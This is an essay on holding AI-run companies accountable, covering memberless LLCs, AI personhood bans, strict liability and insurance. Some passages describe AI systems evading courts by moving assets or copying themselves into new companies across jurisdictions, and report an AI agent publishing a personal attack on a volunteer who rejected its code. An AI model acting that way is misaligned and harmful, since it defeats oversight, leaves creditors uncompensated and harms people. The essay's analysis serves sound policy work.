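People who hold a company to its word usually want compensation, a penalty that gives the company a reason to behave better, and an explanation they can dispute. An AI-run organisation might be able to meet one of these demands without meeting the others. A signed promise of a refund is worth little if the shop has no money and nobody else has to pay, and a customer who does get her money may still want to know why the shop kept it for so long.

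Compensation requires only assets. When someone dies in debt, creditors collect from the estate, which has no beliefs or goals. An insurer can pay for a loss it did not cause.

A penalty deters an organisation only if it would set back the organisation's goals and the threat of it affects what the organisation does. The threat of a fine could not deter a thermostat, but it could more plausibly deter a system that tries to maximise its bank balance, even if that system has no welfare of the kind Butlin and Viebahn think an asserter needs.

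But a fine can't take more than the organisation has. Suppose a firm can gain $20,000 by ignoring refund requests, with a 25% chance of getting caught. The fine has to be over $80,000 for the expected loss to exceed the gain, since 25% of $80,000 is $20,000. If the firm has only $50,000, including the $20,000 gain, its expected loss is at most $12,500. A firm that cares only about its balance will therefore ignore the requests, however large the fine. Small human-run firms have the same problem, but courts can sometimes also imprison their directors or ban them from running companies.

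An explanation that a customer can dispute requires conversability, because something has to recognise a good objection and act on it.

| What the customer wants | What the organisation needs | Who could provide it instead |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Assets | An insurer, or the business that deployed the system |
| Deterrence | Goals that a penalty would set back, and something to lose | People who control the organisation and fear a penalty themselves |
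| An explanation she can dispute | Conversability, and records of what happened | A person who knows why it acted and can change what it does |

To get any of these through a court, she needs someone to sue. *How to Sue a Robot* (Michalski, 2018) explains that she can't sue a robot, because in law it is property. She has to sue a person or a company, so it matters whether software could have a company to itself.

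### A company with no members

A limited liability company, or LLC, is an American type of business whose owners, called members, don't normally owe its debts. A private contract called the operating agreement determines how it makes decisions. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, defends a method for putting software in charge of one:

1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
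2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. She transfers the program's equipment and any relevant intellectual property to the company.
4. She leaves, so the company has no members, but the agreement still gives the program's decisions legal effect.

The company is a legal person, though the program still isn't, so the company can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Bayern says the program needn't be intelligent in any particular way. It could be a simple online broker for computing services. It would need some way to get a lawyer, though, because a court can rule against a defendant who doesn't respond to a lawsuit.

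The fourth step is controversial. Bayern's *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016) quotes a uniform act for LLCs under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. The usual limit in New York is 180 days. Bayern thinks these are default rules that an operating agreement can replace.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer disagrees in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). According to Bayern, Scherer's main argument is that statutes define an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so a company that loses its last member is no longer an LLC. Bayern replies that New York's law applies this definition only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section lets an LLC continue for a time without members. Virginia's law mentions LLCs that have no members when they begin. Bayern adds that one-person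 companies also looked like a loophole a few generations ago.

Bayern seems right that a definition can't settle the question. But a rule that keeps a family business going while the heirs find a new member doesn't obviously allow a business to operate without members permanently. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) also questions Bayern's reading of the statutes.

The founder could avoid the problem by creating two LLCs, making each the only member of the other, and then leaving both. Each company would still have a member, and LoPucki thinks the arrangement probably works in nearly every state. Or she could keep human members who have no power. Bayern imagines paying 1,000 strangers a small sum each to join, and requiring 990 of them to agree to any change. If she also pays 20 of them to always vote no, at most 980 can agree, so the program stays in charge. A law that only banned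 companies without members would achieve little.

Corporations are harder to hand over to software than other firms. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* says that their managers must be natural persons, while other kinds of firm can have legal persons as managers. It would allow AI managers only in private firms that aren't corporations. LoPucki, however, formed a Delaware corporation whose certificate said that an LLC would manage it in place of a board. The state accepted the filing, though a court might still reject the arrangement.

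Bayern argues that one permissive state would be enough, because American states generally let the state where a company was formed govern its internal affairs. But according to a 2016 post on Oxford Law Blogs, it is unclear how far other countries will tolerate new uses of foreign types of company.

Wyoming has laws for decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, whose members typically make decisions through software on a blockchain. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) explains that a DAO can register in Wyoming as an LLC and that a 2024 act created a nonprofit form. The school's clinic has explored whether an AI system could be a DAO's managing member or hold a share in it. The nonprofit form requires at least 100 members, so it isn't a direct route to an organisation with no people in it. Registering would give creditors an organisation to sue,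 but wouldn't ensure that it had any money.

### What could a court do to it?

Bayern originally saw few disadvantages in letting software control companies, since a program can already do almost as much with the help of one willing person. LoPucki replies that this person makes a big difference, because she would probably refuse to do some things and might fear prison or what her friends would think. She also can't copy herself, whereas in some places a program could form another company in an hour and put a copy of itself in charge.

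LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a 90% chance of banning AI-run companies. A program with a company in each could expect one to survive on average. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one survived would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The chance would be lower if legislatures copied one another, as they often do.

Much of LoPucki's article is about crime and terrorism, but he also describes a way for ordinary founders to avoid liability. A founder tells the program to maximise financial returns, lets it work out how, and gives up control. If the program later commits a crime, prosecutors may be unable to prove that she intended it.

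LoPucki thinks that penalties can deter such a company from using particular means, but never from pursuing its goals. This needn't worry a customer much, because the company can pursue profits without harming her if cheating her is unprofitable. Her bigger problem would be collecting the money after winning in court. The court could seize the company's bank account, but the program might already have moved the money to another company. A judge can order human debtors who do this to say where the money went, and jail them if they refuse, but a company run only by software may have nobody to jail.

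Scholars writing in Technical.ly suggest teaching AI systems to obey the law, which would reduce the need for deterrence. That would help when the founder is careful, but a founder who wanted to escape her debts would have little reason to choose a law-abiding program.

Creditors may not know that software controls the company. LoPucki complained in 2018 that most American states registered companies for a fee without asking who was behind them. Congress passed a disclosure law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

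### Electronic persons, and laws against them

A more direct approach would be to make AI systems themselves legal persons. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider this for the most sophisticated robots, which would be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause" (quoted in List). Supporters said this would put robots on a par with companies and let people insure them individually. The roboticist Noel Sharkey objected that manufacturers were trying to escape responsibility for their machines.

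The idea didn't become law. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against it in 2018, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems didn't need legal personality. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on the businesses that provide and use AI systems. The Commission proposed a directive on liability for AI in 2022, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The EU's new product liability rules, which countries must apply from December 2026, cover software. They deal with injuries, damaged property and lost data, so they wouldn't help a customer whose only loss was an unpaid refund.

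Four American states have passed laws denying AI legal personality. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee's bill passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), and the governor signed it. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), published in September, counts similar bills in twelve states since 2022, but only these four had become law by then.

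Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and a Senate committee approved it in April, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). The bill wasn't among the four laws that AI Frontiers listed in September.

The newer bills are more detailed. Missouri's *HB 1769* would exclude AI systems from the definition of a person, declare them non-sentient and bar them from marrying. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would also declare them non-sentient and deny them legal personality. AI Frontiers reports that the bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would stop AI systems from owning property, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for harm.

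Declaring that AI isn't a person would not defeat Bayern's method, because the legal person in his scheme is the LLC. A ban on AI managers would come closer, but a founder could avoid it by forming the company in another state, or by appointing a human manager who had agreed to do whatever the program recommended. Lawmakers who want somebody to be liable would do better to specify who, because a law that only rules out holding an AI system responsible doesn't identify anyone a customer can sue.

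A later legislature can repeal these laws, so The Regulatory Review overstates its objection that they close the question permanently. But they do make it harder to experiment with limited forms of legal status. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* argues that current AI doesn't qualify for legal personality but that future AI might, if it developed morally relevant interests or if giving it personality served society's interests. A legislature could reasonably refuse personality now without also declaring that no AI system is conscious, a question that a vote can't settle.

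### Whom does legal personality protect?

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the best-known case against AI legal personality in 2017, in *Of, for, and by the People*. They accept that lawmakers could make an AI system a legal person, as they did with companies, but argue that they shouldn't. They say people would use these systems to shield themselves from liability, leaving victims with a claim against a machine that couldn't pay and that no court could effectively punish.

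Several people have repeated this charge in 2026. In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, the doctor and bioethicist Adam Schiavi calls it "responsibility laundering" to say that the agent did it and nobody else is to blame. He describes an AI agent that offered code to Matplotlib, a programming library. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer, rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him. The human behind the agent later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said it had acted on its own. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) warns that legal personality could insulate AI companies from liability, and Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports the same worry among lawmakers.

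List replies that if AI systems became legal persons, people would still answer for the roles they had played, just as company directors do now. He is right about moral responsibility. But a company's legal personality does protect its shareholders from its debts, and Bryson and her co-authors fear that kind of protection.

So it matters whether the AI system would be an extra debtor or replace an existing one. Suppose a customer can already claim a refund from the business that deployed a sales system. She is better off if the law also lets her claim from a fund belonging to the system, but worse off if she can claim only from that fund and it holds less money than the business. The Parliament's proposal didn't by itself settle which arrangement would apply.

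In 2025 Joel Leibo and co-authors argued in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that personhood is a bundle of rights and obligations that societies can assign separately. A legislature could require an AI system to keep a reserve fund, and let people sue it, without letting it vote or deciding whether it is conscious. The law already treats some things this way. A creditor whose debtor is abroad can sometimes have the debtor's ship arrested in port and sold, without anyone having to decide whether the ship is morally responsible.

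This approach makes the disagreement much easier to handle because people can argue about each obligation separately. It doesn't remove the danger of shielding, since a legislature could still transfer an obligation to an AI system and release the humans who previously held it. *Legal Personhood as Functional Instrument* (Brensing, 2026) also separates legal status from consciousness, and proposes limited personality through a two-tier company structure.

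In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems should have rights as well as obligations. They consider powerful systems whose goals conflict with ours. If such a system has no rights, people can switch it off or take whatever it produces, so it has little to lose by fighting them. If it could own property and enforce contracts, it could get some of what it wants through trade, and it would lose those future gains if it attacked or cheated its trading partners. They conclude that these rights would make people safer, whether or not AI systems can suffer.

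An AI system that can keep what it earns has a reason to pay an ordinary refund, because a court could take its money and a refusal could damage its reputation. But this works only if having money helps the system achieve its goals. A system whose only goal is to win one large contract would have no reason to pay refunds afterwards. LoPucki would add that property makes a dangerous system more dangerous. Both points seem right, so the case for property rights is stronger for a system whose goals we understand and whose spending someone can monitor.

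### List's proposal and Da Silva's reply

List proposes that regulators let an autonomous AI system start work in a high-stakes setting only if the system, or at least its legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible for what it does. He doesn't want anyone to escape liability by claiming that "the algorithm did it". Society would decide which settings count as high-stakes, and his examples include medicine, finance and the military. The system or its representatives might also need assets, guarantees or insurance to cover fines and compensation.

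Where nobody can build a system fit to be held responsible, List suggests *strict liability*, under which the owner or operator pays for the harm even if they weren't at fault. Food businesses already face rules like this. He expects strict liability to encourage safer systems and to make operators buy insurance.

Michael Da Silva rejects both parts of the proposal in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*. He thinks requiring AI systems to be able to make moral judgements is too demanding. Medical AI might come to diagnose patients more accurately than doctors do without ever being able to make such judgements. Banning it would lead to deaths, and regulators could instead test it and withdraw it if it proved dangerous.

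List could answer that his proposal doesn't ban the diagnostic system, because someone else can take on the liability. Da Silva thinks that would often be unfair. A responsibility gap arises because the developer, the hospital and the doctor all took proper care, so none of them is fully responsible for the harm. Making one of them pay anyway would treat that party as fully responsible when it isn't. He also thinks there is no obvious candidate to take on the liability. Board members control a company and have agreed to answer for it, but a developer may lose contact with a system that keeps learning after the sale, and the hospital may not notice every change.

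He prefers a no-fault insurance scheme for medical AI, which would compensate injured patients without holding anyone liable. This is attractive for medicine, but somebody has to fund it. If developers and hospitals pay the premiums, careful ones still pay for harms that weren't their fault. But they share the cost, so no single one faces ruin, and nobody has to accept blame. That is an improvement, though the scheme differs less from strict liability than it first appears to, since operators under strict liability would buy insurance too.

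Da Silva's complaint about fairness is also much weaker when an organisation breaks a promise. If a business takes a customer's deposit and its AI system fails to make the booking, returning the deposit isn't an unfair burden, because the customer got nothing for it. This is true even if nobody could have predicted the failure.

### A company that owes $400,000 and has $50,000

Suppose an AI-run company takes bookings for wedding venues. A hundred couples pay deposits of $4,000 each. The AI spends most of the money on advertising, expecting new deposits to cover the venues, but too few arrive. The company now owes the couples $400,000 and has $50,000 left. It has no other creditors, and legal costs are zero.

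With limited liability and nothing else, the couples share $50,000, or 12.5 cents for each dollar they are owed. Each couple gets $500 and loses $3,500. A court might make the founder pay more if she had taken money out of the company improperly or deceived the customers herself. If she only set it up and left, the couples may get nothing from her.

Limited liability also encourages the company to gamble. Suppose the advertising had an even chance of making $100,000 or of leaving the couples in this position. The company itself can lose only $50,000, so it expects to gain 0.5 × $100,000 − 0.5 × $50,000, or $25,000. For the company and the couples together, the expected result is 0.5 × $100,000 − 0.5 × $400,000, a loss of $150,000. A program that maximised the company's expected balance would take the gamble without any malice or error.

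Suppose the law had required the company to insure its customers against a failure to deliver. An ordinary liability policy might not cover unpaid refunds, so the company would need something more like the protection that European travel companies must arrange for package holidays in case they go bust. If the policy covers $500,000 and the company bears the first $20,000 of any loss, the insurer pays $380,000 and every couple gets the full $4,000. If it covers only $250,000, the couples get that plus the company's $50,000, or $3,000 each.

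The third possibility is strict liability for the deployer, meaning the person or business that put the system to work. A deployer with enough money pays the missing $350,000, but if the deployer has only $100,000, the couples share $150,000, or $1,500 each.

| Rule | Company pays | Others pay | Each couple gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability only | $50,000 | $0 | $500 |
| Insurance up to $500,000 | $20,000 | $380,000 | $4,000 |
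| Insurance up to $250,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 | $3,000 |
| Strict liability, rich deployer | $50,000 | $350,000 | $4,000 |
| Strict liability, deployer with $100,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $1,500 |

Strict liability gives the deployer a good reason to limit in advance what the system can spend. But it depends on finding a deployer who can pay. The founder of a memberless company has deliberately left, and she could make another company with almost no assets the official deployer. The law could keep founders liable after they leave, which would remove much of their reason to leave.

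Insurance doesn't depend on the deployer's wealth, and the insurer has its own reasons to supervise the company. If 2% of similar companies failed each year and each failure cost the insurer $380,000, it would have to charge each company at least $7,600 a year to break even. It might offer a lower price to a company that kept deposits in a separate account. But nobody yet has long records of how often AI-run companies fail, so insurers may charge a lot or refuse to cover them. A refusal would also warn customers, who have little reason to trust a company with $400,000 if no insurer will cover it.

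Liability without fault and compulsory insurance work well together, as they do for car owners in some countries. For the wedding company, I would want both, plus a requirement to keep deposits separate until the venues are booked. That requirement is probably the cheapest of the three, and it would have prevented the problem.

### Who gives the explanation?

Even if the insurer refunds every couple, the couples may want to know why they have no venue, and the insurer can tell them only that the company failed. Da Silva's no-fault scheme has the same limitation, because it is designed to compensate people without deciding who should answer for what happened.

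List mentions a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", which would record a system's inputs and internal state, like an aircraft's flight recorder. Such a record might help investigators find that the wedding company's system knew it couldn't pay for the venues and went on taking deposits. But a recording can't respond when a couple asks why the company kept their deposit after they had cancelled. Something has to consider whether keeping it was justified, and correct the decision if it wasn't.

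Schiavi wants a human being to answer for what an AI agent does. Under authorised agency, his alternative to legal personality, a named person sets out in detail what the agent may do and to whom, and remains answerable even if it goes beyond those limits. She can always switch it off, and everything it does must be traceable to her.

He argues that AI agents can't do the job themselves because they can't bear sanctions, repair damage, apologise or ask forgiveness. But a system can pay a refund without being sorry, and it might explain a decision accurately if it has good records. The named person would then be most useful when the system gave a false explanation or refused to change.

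She could easily become a scapegoat, though. If the wedding company pays someone $200 a month to put her name on its website, she can't explain much about a system she has never examined, and she can't refund $400,000. Schiavi says her authority must be real, so she needs time, information and power, like an employee who approves refunds. She would also need insurance, because few sensible people would take the job without it.

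A memberless company has nobody in this role. Its lawyer can pass on the program's output and argue the company's case, but normally can't decide to change how it treats customers. American states already require an LLC to have a registered agent, a person or business with an address for receiving legal papers. They could require a company run by software to name someone who can also explain its decisions and stop it, and they could dissolve the company if that person leaves and isn't replaced.
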